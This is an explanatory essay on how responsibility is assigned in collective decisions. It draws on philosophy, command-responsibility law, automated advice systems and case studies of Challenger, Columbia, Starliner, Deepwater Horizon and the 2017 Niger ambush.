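A **responsibility void** is an outcome that several people bring about but for which none of them is responsible. Whether the explosion is one depends on how strictly we interpret the idea that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) analyses a version in which a person is responsible only if at some point they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Under majority rule, none of the five launch panel members could have done that, so nobody is responsible for the explosion. If each member had a veto, all five are responsible.

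Naumov and Tao proved that, when everyone knows the moves already made, a procedure always leaves someone responsible if and only if it always reaches a point where one person can settle the matter either way. In their example, a dean may decide a question or refer it to a committee of three. The dean is responsible whatever happens, and the committee members are not. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, by contrast, participants mostly punished the delegate rather than the person who had delegated the decision.

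*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) deals with the opposite problem, in which several people are responsible at once and can blame one another. When people act in turn and can see the earlier moves, every procedure that always avoids this problem ends up leaving the whole choice to one person. Giving all five members a veto therefore ensures that someone is responsible for a bad "go", but it also lets them blame one another.

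The strict test is hard to accept for a wrongful "no-go". Launching a Minuteman II nuclear missile required an order from the president and two officers turning their keys together, with the keys too far apart for one person to turn both. If they launch, all three people are responsible under this test, because any of them could have prevented it. But if one officer refuses a justified order, nobody is responsible, because that officer could not have guaranteed a launch alone. By the same reasoning, a panel member who blocked an urgent rescue flight out of spite would escape responsibility if all five members voted at the same moment.

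In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees use a looser definition of avoiding an outcome. A responsible person must be capable of making decisions, must have contributed causally, and must have had a way to lower the chance of contributing, but need not have had control over the result. Each of the five could have said "no-go", so being outvoted is normally no excuse. Braham and van Hees think responsibility voids are unlikely in committees, though one could arise if every member justifiably but falsely believed they had no chance of making a difference.

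Braham and van Hees apply this to a puzzle from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Suppose a panel of five votes separately on the seals, the weather and the heat shield, and launches if each gets a majority. Two members doubt the seals, two others doubt the heat shield, and the fifth doubts the weather. Every item passes, so the rocket flies even though all five think it should not. Pettit held that no individual is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted against every item to stop the launch. That is true, but reviewers would have to give false answers on their own specialities, which would make the sign-offs unreliable for everyone else. A final vote on whether to launch would be a better remedy.

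Beyond committees, Braham and van Hees take voids, in which no one is responsible for an outcome, more seriously. They proved that with at least three possible outcomes, any procedure that never leaves a void and has no dictator must sometimes make different people responsible for different features of the result. They accept this, although it makes it harder to say who bears more responsibility overall.

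### A superior who was not in the room

The public may want to punish someone who never voted, such as the programme head who appointed the panel. International criminal law has detailed rules for superiors who gave no order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their control. This **command responsibility** applies, as quoted in *Prosecutor v. Bemba*, if they knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish them. The test of knowledge is harder to meet for civilian superiors, who must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, according to the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*.

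The rules apply to the panel only by analogy, because a launch accident is not a war crime. If the seal report had been lying unread on the programme head's desk, he might well be responsible under the military standard, but under the civilian standard he would be responsible only if he had realised what it contained and chosen to ignore it.

Some lawyers object that the "should have known" standard punishes carelessness as if it were an intentional atrocity. The usual reply is that superiors are responsible only for their own failure to take measures within their power to control their forces. How much this limit protects them depends on the judges. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, over crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The ICC explained that the trial judges had made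 serious errors in assessing what he could have done, given the limits he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country.

According to a passage of the judgment excerpted in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must leave it free to do its work, and judges cannot fault him merely because it falls short. Under that reasoning, the programme head would not be to blame just because his panel reviewed the seals badly. But the two dissenting judges thought the trial court had been right about Bemba's measures, according to the ICC's *Questions and Answers on the Appeals Judgment in the Bemba case* (2018), and Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* called the majority's explanations problematic. The majority's rule protects a superior who wants honest advice, but it could also protect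 one who only wants someone else to blame, unless judges also look at whether he gave the panel the time, information and power it needed.

### When a machine gives the advice

Suppose a learning system trained on thousands of past tests replaces the seal engineer. It reports "go", and nobody can explain why it missed the leak. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and operators of such machines cannot in principle predict how the machines will behave, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for what they do. He concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a **responsibility gap** that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

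Thompson's point about foresight is a good answer to much of this. The people who put the system on the panel knew that learning systems make errors nobody can predict, and they chose to rely on one without a second check on the seals. They can be blamed for that choice without having predicted this particular error. Matthias's argument still has some force when people test a system carefully, add sensible checks and then face a failure nobody had reason to expect. Blame may then be out of place, but somebody can still be held accountable by having to explain the decision and pay compensation.

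When responsibility is unclear, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a **moral crumple zone**, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation. John Naughton, in *This morning's Observer column*, mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car. On the launch panel, the person blamed might be a console operator who had a few seconds to question the system's "go" and no access to the test data. Similar doubts about blaming the nearest people arose when US prosecutors charged two rig supervisors after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon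 explosion.

An operator who takes the blame isn't necessarily a scapegoat. A modern airliner flies under software control for most of a flight, yet US regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout (Slate, *Why do blame humans when automation fails?*, 2016). Defenders of that rule can argue that it gives pilots a reason to stay alert, and that they accepted the duty along with the job. This is persuasive if the pilots have the training, information and time to take over. It's much weaker for the console operator, who could not have found the bad seal however alert he was. An investigator can check whether the argument applies by asking what a competent person with the same information and time would have done. If that person would have done the same thing, the operator's name on the approval is very weak evidence that he was at fault.

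## How rocket launches are approved

NASA is a good test case for these ideas about responsibility because investigators published what they learned about the decisions that preceded its two fatal shuttle accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. NASA changed its approval process after each accident. A troubled flight in 2024 and the Artemis II mission in 2026 then tested the changes.

### From certificate to poll

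Most of the approval for a launch happens before the launch director polls the stations. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the process NASA followed in 1986. The companies that built each part certified in writing that it was ready to fly (Level IV). NASA's project managers at three field centres reviewed and endorsed the certificates (Level III). The results went to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme (Level II). About two weeks before launch, Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, chaired a final flight readiness review (Level I). Forty-eight hours before lift-off, a mission management team took over, and it met a day before launch to deal with anything new. The countdown came last, with its written launch criteria and its poll.

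Each level relied on reports from the level below, and one known fault never reached the top. The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built from stacked segments, and at each joint two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, were meant to keep burning gas from escaping. Since December 1982, NASA had listed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Gas had eroded O-rings on several flights.

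In July 1985 engineers found signs that a primary ring had failed on an earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama, imposed a launch constraint, which bars further flights until someone resolves or waives the problem. He then waived it six times in a row. He could both impose and waive the constraint, and no procedure required him to tell anyone higher up. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

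The booster project also didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly. NASA logged anomalies and tracked them from flight to flight, so this helped keep the problem from reaching Aldrich. On 9 January 1986 Joe Kilminster, a vice-president at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, signed the certificate for Challenger's boosters. Neither his certificate nor the several inches of paper from the other reviews mentioned the O-rings.

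*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) praises the power of a single "no-go" in the launch poll, but that power protects a crew only if the people polled know about the problem.

### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, crosswinds forced NASA to postpone Challenger's launch to 9:38 the next morning. Managers polled the team on the new time, and nobody raised a concern about the boosters. That afternoon the mission management team discussed a forecast that temperatures would stay in the low twenties Fahrenheit (around −5°C) for about eleven hours. They worried about the water systems on the launch pad and asked everyone to call if other problems came up.

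At Thiokol's plant in Utah, engineer Robert Ebeling heard the forecast and called a meeting. The engineers knew that the worst leak of hot gas past a primary O-ring had come on the coldest flight, a year earlier, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Cold rubber hardens and takes longer to press into the gap. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared this to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told Ebeling to involve Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, and said whether to launch should be an engineering decision.

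Thiokol explained the problem to Marshall in a teleconference at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood that the company wanted a delay, and he advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into. He later confirmed to the Commission that it was his decision not to take the matter to Aldrich.

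In a second call, at 8:45, Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Marshall's managers challenged his reasoning. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). When the managers asked Boisjoly to put a number on the danger, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. At some point that night, Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch.

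The 24 successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would happen about 38% of the time.

Hardy also said he would not recommend a launch over the contractor's objection, and Kilminster said he could not recommend one. At that point, the launch could effectively go ahead only if Thiokol withdrew its objection.

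Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about half an hour. Four managers and about ten engineers took part. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from earlier flights. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Boisjoly did not remember anyone in the room speaking in favour of the launch. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers decided among themselves.

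They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary didn't. The second reason contradicted NASA's own classification of the joint as having no backup.

Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that night he felt he had to prove that they weren't. Nobody could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints did not fail, so a proof that all of them would fail in the cold would have been wrong.

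At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still disagreed, but nobody had polled him or asked him to help with the final chart.

McDonald kept arguing at the launch site, saying he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong. Mulloy and Reinartz then phoned Aldrich about rough seas, which were keeping ships from the booster recovery area, but didn't mention the O-rings. The next morning an ice inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) on part of the right booster. The team didn't report this because no launch criterion covered surface temperature. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

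| Person | Position | What he had heard before lift-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz | Booster project manager and his superior | Thiokol's objection and its reversal, but not the argument during the break |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the chain that approved launches | Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold, and the two sides had settled it |
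| Arnold Aldrich | Shuttle programme manager | Nothing about the objection |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about the objection |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight, who chaired the final review | Nothing about the objection |

Thomas told the Commission that with this information he would not have launched below 53°F.

### Two explanations of the Challenger decision

The Rogers Commission concluded that the decision process was seriously flawed. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the centre, summarises the case against the managers as a failure to pass on a danger they knew or should have known about.

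Mulloy said in his defence that the dispute was a Level III matter and that his level had resolved it. He said no waiver was needed because nobody had violated a launch criterion. Aldrich said that the programme's rules required critical problems to be referred up to him. Both could be right about the rules, because the people closest to a problem judged whether it was critical.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan took Mulloy's side on this point. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that Marshall's managers had broken no important rule and had not knowingly gambled with the crew. She attributed their decisions to the **normalisation of deviance**, a process by which a group comes to accept evidence of danger as normal. When a flight came back with a damaged O-ring, engineers and managers formally recognised the added risk, examined the evidence and formally accepted the risk.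 The next shuttle flew safely, and its damaged O-ring looked like something they already understood. Each acceptance became the starting point for the next, and none looked reckless at the time.

Vaughan argues that Marshall's managers also applied their usual standards on the night before the launch. They expected engineers to support a claim with numbers, but Boisjoly had photographs and judgement. The contractor then changed its advice and put the change in writing. The Commission thought the managers had departed from good practice, whereas Vaughan thought the disaster came from following the accepted practice of the time.

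Vaughan's account better fits the years before the launch, when Mulloy issued his waivers through an official procedure and Thiokol and Marshall both believed that the O-rings had plenty of margin. The Commission's account better fits the last night, when Thiokol's engineers recognised that the forecast was outside their experience and their managers reversed the recommendation without new tests of the O-rings in the cold. Lund's testimony leaves the motive unclear. He said that he had not noticed for several days that the burden of proof had switched, which sounds more like habit than a wish to please a customer.

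The two accounts also overlap. The Rogers Commission titled one chapter "An Accident Rooted in History", so it did not attribute the accident to one evening alone. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work later in 1986, blamed years of poor technical decisions about the joint more than bad communication.

The disagreement matters most for the remedy. If the Commission was right, NASA needed managers who would report upwards and a rule requiring them to, whereas Vaughan's account implies that even careful and honest successors would drift in the same way unless someone outside the group judged each exception.

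### Columbia and the separation of technical authority

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers regarded it mainly as a maintenance problem. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report in August 2003 and gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

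NASA's leaders had set a deadline of 19 February 2004 for completing the core of the International Space Station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this deadline had influenced managers, who kept flying the shuttle after a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002. The Board also found that the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget and the technical requirements, including waivers, and that the safety staff who were supposed to check the programme depended on it for money.

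The most troubling findings concern dissent. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. They made one request through engineering managers, outside the mission's chain of command. The mission managers thought the pictures were wanted but not needed, and cancelled an inquiry the military had already begun. The engineers therefore needed evidence that the shuttle was in danger to get the pictures that might have provided it. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but didn't send it. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalls concluding from his earlier research on Columbia that NASA's culture and team dynamics made it hard for technical experts to dissent or share bad news.

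The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control every waiver of a technical requirement, be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA eventually created separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. They report through their own chain and are not funded by the programmes they check. Most of them still work at the same field centres as those programmes, so their independence depends mainly on their separate funding and reporting lines.

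A programme manager still makes the decision. When there is a risk to human safety, NASA's rules require the technical authorities to agree that the risk is acceptable. The people who will take the risk, or their representative, must also consent, and the responsible manager must formally accept it. If a technical authority refuses to agree, the disagreement goes up the chain of command. Other staff can escalate disagreements in a similar way through NASA's formal dissent process. These changes apply a remedy for the volunteer's dilemma by making it a named person's job to object.

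### Starliner's empty return

In June 2024 two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, flew to the space station on Starliner, a capsule Boeing built under contract to NASA. The test flight was due to last a week or two. During the approach, five thrusters failed and the capsule lost the ability to move forward. The crew and mission control recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home on Starliner or wait months for a Dragon capsule, made by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

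After about two months of tests, engineers still could not quantify the risk of more thruster failures. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September, and another thruster, this one in the crew module, failed during the descent. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, said after the landing that NASA had been right to keep the crew off, although The Space Review reported that none of the problems would have prevented a safe return. But the spacecraft had lost safety margin. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), NASA's investigators found that a crew would have died if the one remaining backup thruster had failed.

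At first the decision looked like a success for the reforms. Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the fatal Apollo 1 fire of 1967, had sat in on the deliberations. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Praises NASA’s Response To Starliner CFT Anomalies* (2024) quoted the panel's chair praising NASA's "healthy safety culture". The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) added that technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that the capsule was safe, instead of making dissenters prove that it wasn't.

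NASA's investigation, released in February 2026 and based on 66 interviews, describes something much closer to Challenger. According to a passage that Roberto quotes, technical authorities and other NASA groups felt that the programme's leaders undervalued or ignored their input. Senior officials had to step in to get more data analysed before the final decision. One interviewee said people were asking "Why bother?" because a leader was already pushing for one outcome. Others described yelling in meetings, and some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

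The panel and the investigators may have seen different stages of the same dispute, since the investigators wrote that matters improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed key personnel. Panel members also sat in on formal reviews, where people tend to behave better, while interviewees had months to reflect and perhaps to settle scores. The interviews are better evidence of what it felt like to dissent, but both sources agree that the capsule should have come back empty.

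The panel's first report had already found confusion about who had the authority to make which decisions. Boeing directed a meeting that assessed the data, a NASA board then asked for more analysis, and the panel could not tell how the two were related. It was also unclear how NASA came to waive a redundancy requirement for the crew module's thrusters, apparently without the data to justify it. One of those thrusters then failed during the return flight. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), the investigators blamed overlapping roles between Boeing and two NASA programmes.

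The panel's 2025 report criticised NASA for never declaring a mishap or a close call while the capsule was in orbit. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel calling this "a diffusion of safety accountability". A declaration would have handed the investigation to NASA's safety office, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. It might also have changed the starting assumption. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, contrasted trying to prove Starliner safe with treating it as "no-go" until engineers were sure the failures wouldn't recur.

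Some of the older causes had also returned. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem behind the failures. The Space Review reports that the programme was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months of a five-year period. NASA admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Vaughan's mechanism explains the acceptance of the thruster risk well. The frequent closeness to a launch date and the wish for two companies resemble the schedule pressure that the Columbia investigators described.

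Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that the leadership failures behind Starliner's crewed test flight extended up to the administrator at the time. He classed the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, and promised "leadership accountability". He was judging his predecessors, and he had flown twice on SpaceX's competing Dragon capsule, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) notes. His admission still carries weight because he put much of the blame on NASA for accepting the capsule. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the next uncrewed flight could still be a year away.

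The reforms seem to have helped in 2024, since the objectors had official standing and senior managers eventually ordered the analysis they wanted. But NASA also had a second spacecraft available. Some interviewees thought that leaders with a shuttle background assumed that accepting the risk was the only real way home, as it had been for the shuttle. It's impossible to know whether the technical authorities would have prevailed without the second spacecraft.

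### Artemis II's heat shield

NASA had longer to decide about the Artemis II heat shield, and it could choose not to launch. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* describes the early stages of that decision. In April 2024, the programme set up an independent team to review NASA's own investigation, sixteen months after the uncrewed test capsule came back with a damaged shield. By October, NASA had identified a probable cause. In December, it announced the new return path for Artemis II and a corrected shield for later capsules.

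Unlike with the O-rings, NASA treated this damage as a fault to explain, brought in reviewers from outside the programme, and presented the remaining risk to senior managers before they approved the flight. The outside checking was still limited, because the chair of the review team also sat on the safety panel, though in a separate capacity, and the panel had not examined the engineering when NASA announced its plan. According to NASA, the panel had noted progress on the mission's readiness by February 2026.

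As it had with the shuttle, NASA flew a part that had not behaved as designed and relied on analysis to show that the new return path would keep it within safe limits. No earlier flight had tested this shield on that path. Under Vaughan's theory, such a decision isn't necessarily wrong, but the people who make it are badly placed to notice when they have begun to accept too much risk.

Nobody inside NASA dissented at the readiness review in March 2026. Nobody dissented on the Challenger call either when Reinartz asked, although several Thiokol engineers opposed the launch. Unanimity at the last meeting is good evidence only if people with doubts had a real chance to raise them earlier. An outsider could learn more about whether they had that chance from a record of the objections NASA received before March, and its answers, than from the vote.

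## When the real chain of command differs from the one on paper

After the Challenger accident, investigators could reconstruct most of what each NASA manager had known, because approvals went through fixed levels and left a long paper trail. Drilling crews and military units often decide faster and write less down. A supervisor with the final say may defer to a colleague who sounds more certain, or an officer may approve a mission that only his superior had the authority to approve. Afterwards, people disagree, sometimes sincerely, about who gave the approval.

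### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an oil well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico. BP ran the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed the drill crew, and Halliburton had pumped the cement meant to seal the bottom. BP wanted to leave the well sealed for a while, so the crew had to replace the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding back the oil and gas, with much lighter seawater. On 20 April they had to find out whether the cement would hold without the mud.

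They used a negative pressure test. The crew pumps in enough seawater to lower the pressure in the well, lets out the remaining pressure until the gauge reads zero, and closes the valve. The well is sealed if the gauge stays at zero, but if the pressure climbs again, something is leaking in. The crew could read the pressure on two pipes, the drill pipe and a side pipe called the kill line. The *Chief Counsel's Report*, written for the presidential commission on the spill, compares the pipes to two straws in the same glass of water, so both should show the same pressure.

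| Time | What the crew did | Pressure in pounds per square inch (psi) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 5 p.m. | Opened the drill pipe | Fell only to 260, then rose to 1,262 |
| About 5:25 p.m. | Tightened a leaking seal and opened the drill pipe again | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 |
| About 6 p.m. | Let the pressure out through the kill line | Fell almost to 0, then rose to 1,400 on the drill pipe |
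| From about 7:15 p.m. | Watched the open kill line for 30 minutes | Kill line stayed at 0, drill pipe stayed at 1,400 |

A pressure of 1,400 psi is about 95 times atmospheric pressure, and roughly what the oil and gas would have produced at the surface with no cement in the well. The kill line probably read zero because it was blocked. One possible cause is the fluid that BP used to keep the mud and seawater apart. BP had made it from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, which meant the company didn't have to ship the leftovers ashore as hazardous waste.

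BP had two supervisors on the rig, called well site leaders: Robert Kaluza, who worked the day shift, and Donald Vidrine, who relieved him that evening. Both saw that the 1,400 psi pressure reading needed explaining. According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, who supervised Transocean's drill crew, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which mud above a closed rubber seal pushed down on it and raised the pressure in the well below. He told them it happened all the time, and Dewey Revette, the driller, said he had seen it too. A BP trainee asked about it and accepted the answer. Vidrine kept talking about the reading for so long that the crew found it funny.

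Every expert the commission's lawyers consulted said the bladder effect does not exist. Even if it did, the pressure would have disappeared when the crew opened the pipes.

On paper, the roles were fairly clear. By industry practice the well site leader made the final decision on the test, because it was BP's well. Transocean's crew could stop work if they thought something was wrong, and BP could not force them to continue. The commission's lawyers concluded that in practice the group decided together. The drill crew argued that the test had passed, the well site leaders came to agree, and the wish for consensus probably obscured who was responsible for what. At about 7:55 p.m. the well site leaders declared the test a success, and nobody objected. The well site leaders could take the crew's confidence as expert approval, then give a decision that the crew could take as permission.

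A written standard might have ended the argument, but neither company had a standard procedure for the test, US regulators did not require it, and the industry had no common practice. One set of instructions for the rig read only "conduct negative test". Nobody had worked out beforehand how much fluid should flow out, so nobody noticed that about 15 barrels came out at one point, when a sealed well would have released three to five. Kaluza told BP's investigators that the team had never discussed what to do if the test failed.

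There was one more chance to catch the problem shortly before 9 p.m., when Vidrine spoke by telephone with Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer in Houston. The commission's lawyers wrote that Vidrine mentioned problems with the test but said the crew had resolved them. According to BP's notes of an interview with Hafle, he said he told Vidrine that a properly set-up test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. Vidrine answered that he had watched the kill line for half an hour without seeing a drip, and Hafle assumed there was no problem.

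Hafle had the well's data on a screen in front of him. Carl Barbier, the federal judge who tried the civil case, found that the crew still had 36 minutes after the call ended to close the well and prevent the blowout. Neither man stopped the work. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing eleven people.

People's accounts afterwards depended on which company they worked for. Transocean argued that its crew were tradesmen who could not have been expected to interpret such a complicated test, although it relied on them to spot leaks while drilling. BP's engineering managers replied that the crew knew how to run the test and didn't need detailed instructions. Kaluza was still defending the bladder effect a week later. The story that Anderson and Revette talked BP's men into accepting this explanation comes from BP's witnesses, and Transocean has disputed it. The commission's lawyers found no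 testimony or document that contradicts it, but both men died in the explosion and could not give their own accounts.

Barbier held both companies responsible for misreading the test but blamed BP more because it had the final say and its men could have asked its engineers ashore. According to Ezel's *Carl J. Barbier*, a summary of his rulings, he assigned 67% of the fault for the whole disaster to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

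BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other charges and agreed to pay $4 billion (Insurance Journal, 2016). Prosecutors charged Kaluza and Vidrine with 22 counts of manslaughter each. The courts threw out half of these, ruling that the men's work was not part of running a ship, and the government dropped the rest after deciding that the case did not amount to gross negligence (Lincoln Daily News, *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*). Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received ten months' probation (Associated Press, 2016). Kaluza went to trial on the same charge. His lawyers said that he was only filling in on the rig and had deferred to the more experienced Vidrine (Splash247). The jury acquitted him in under two hours.

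Prosecutors did not charge anyone in BP's chain of command ashore, including the people who had sent Kaluza and Vidrine out without a procedure, and nobody went to prison. Kaluza and Vidrine were not quite in a moral crumple zone, since as well site leaders they could have stopped the work. Even the people who sent them may not have known who was in charge. BP had reorganised its drilling staff before the blowout, and Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* quotes an internal message whose writer asked, "What is my authority?"

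### Who may approve a military mission

Armed forces try to prevent this kind of confusion by deciding in advance who may approve what. A US special operations team that wants to carry out a mission sends a higher headquarters a concept of operations, or CONOPS, usually a set of slides describing the type of mission, its risks and the support it needs. More dangerous missions need approval from higher up. Under Army principles, the leader who would have to answer for an accident should be the one to accept the risk. By the end of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, approval often also depended on whether particular safeguards were in place, according to War on the Rocks' *Managing Risk for Special Operations Forces in Large-Scale Combat Operations*.

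How high the decision should go is a dilemma. Howe (1995), in *Risk in Military Operations*, divided an operation's risk into the risk of military failure and the risk of political failure, each measured as its probability multiplied by its severity. Political leaders who keep tight control reduce the political risk because they can keep the tactics in line with policy, but they raise the military risk because the commander can't react freely when something goes wrong. Total risk is lowest somewhere between full control and full delegation. In Howe's model of a typical commando raid, that point is reached when leaders delegate slightly less than half of the control, though the figure depends heavily on the curves he assumed.

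In *The Roles of Decision Makers in Special Operations*, Aykac (2016) used four hostage rescues to argue that senior leaders should be closely involved in approving an operation but should mostly stay out of its execution. This is sensible for a raid that leaders plan and launch once, but it gives less guidance when the mission changes after the team has left.

### Tongo Tongo

The real chain of command differed from the one on paper during a US mission in Niger in October 2017. Captain Michael Perozeni led a small team of Green Berets, US Army special forces soldiers, working with Nigerien troops. On paper, his chain of command ran through a major's post in the capital, Niamey, a lieutenant colonel in Chad, a colonel in Germany, and two generals. On 3 October the team and its partners drove out to look for a local Islamic State leader.

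According to U.S. Africa Command's *Executive Summary (EXSUM) of Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation Findings*, the aim was to find the man and capture him if possible. Such a mission needed approval from the lieutenant colonel in Chad. The team's paperwork described a milder mission, and another captain, who was standing in for the major in Niamey, approved it, mistakenly believing he had the authority. Nobody above him knew the mission's real aim.

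The approval came from too low a level, which may have been an honest mistake. Different headquarters had contradictory tables of who could approve which missions, and officers often copied old plans into new ones. Major General Roger Cloutier, who led the investigation, said that the team's packet was identical to an earlier one and that nobody had intended to deceive (Air Force Times, 2018).

The team didn't find their man. Surveillance aircraft then located him at a campsite near the border with Mali, and the lieutenant colonel, David Painter, ordered a raid. A second team was to fly in by helicopter and lead the raid, with Perozeni's team in support. When the helicopters turned back, Painter ordered Perozeni's team to go alone. The camp was empty. On the way home on 4 October the soldiers stopped for water at the village of Tongo Tongo, and a much larger force ambushed them as they left.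 Four Americans and four Nigeriens died.

Africa Command's account gives prominence to the team's misleading paperwork, but that paperwork was for the first mission, and the ambush followed the raid. Painter ordered the raid and had the formal authority to do so. People dispute how much he and his superiors knew when he ordered it.

*Pentagon's claims of rogue Green Berets challenged in ABC News documentary* (Meek, 2021) reported that Perozeni objected adamantly in several calls and texts to his company headquarters. His team was lightly armed and had no backup and no way to evacuate the wounded. The 35 Nigeriens with him had gone 24 hours without sleep and run out of food and water. He was told that Painter had overruled him. Africa Command's report recorded only that he said he preferred to return to base.

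Colonel Bradley Moses, Painter's superior in Germany, told ABC that he knew the team was taking over the raid but had heard nothing of the objections. He said he would have phoned Perozeni himself if he had. CBS News' *Pentagon probe finds soldiers in Niger ambush weren't prepared for mission* gives a conflicting account from a relative of one of the soldiers. The relative, who had been briefed on the inquiry, understood that Moses had given the order. Most of the other evidence suggests that Painter gave it.

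The aim of the first mission is also disputed. Mark Mitchell, a senior Pentagon official at the time, said the team had gone out only to find and track the man. He thought senior officers were trying to clear everyone above the team when they accused it of misdescribing its mission.

Whichever account of the first mission is right, a correct signature would not have solved the problem with the raid. Perozeni could not veto the order, and his reasons for objecting seem to have stopped at the officer who overruled him. Under NASA's rules on formal dissent, they would have gone to managers above that officer. A captain in the field can appeal to a colonel on another continent only if someone passes the message on or he goes over his commander's head, which few officers do lightly during an operation.

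The first punishments went to people low in the chain of command, with one exception. Army Times (2018) listed six people, among them Perozeni, his second in command and Major General Marcus Hicks, who commanded US special operations troops in Africa. The list also included Major Alan Van Saun, the company commander, who was in North Carolina during the ambush while the acting captain filled his post. Painter and Moses were not on the list. James Mattis, then secretary of defense, was angry about this, and Marine Corps Times (2018) then reported that Painter would also be reprimanded.

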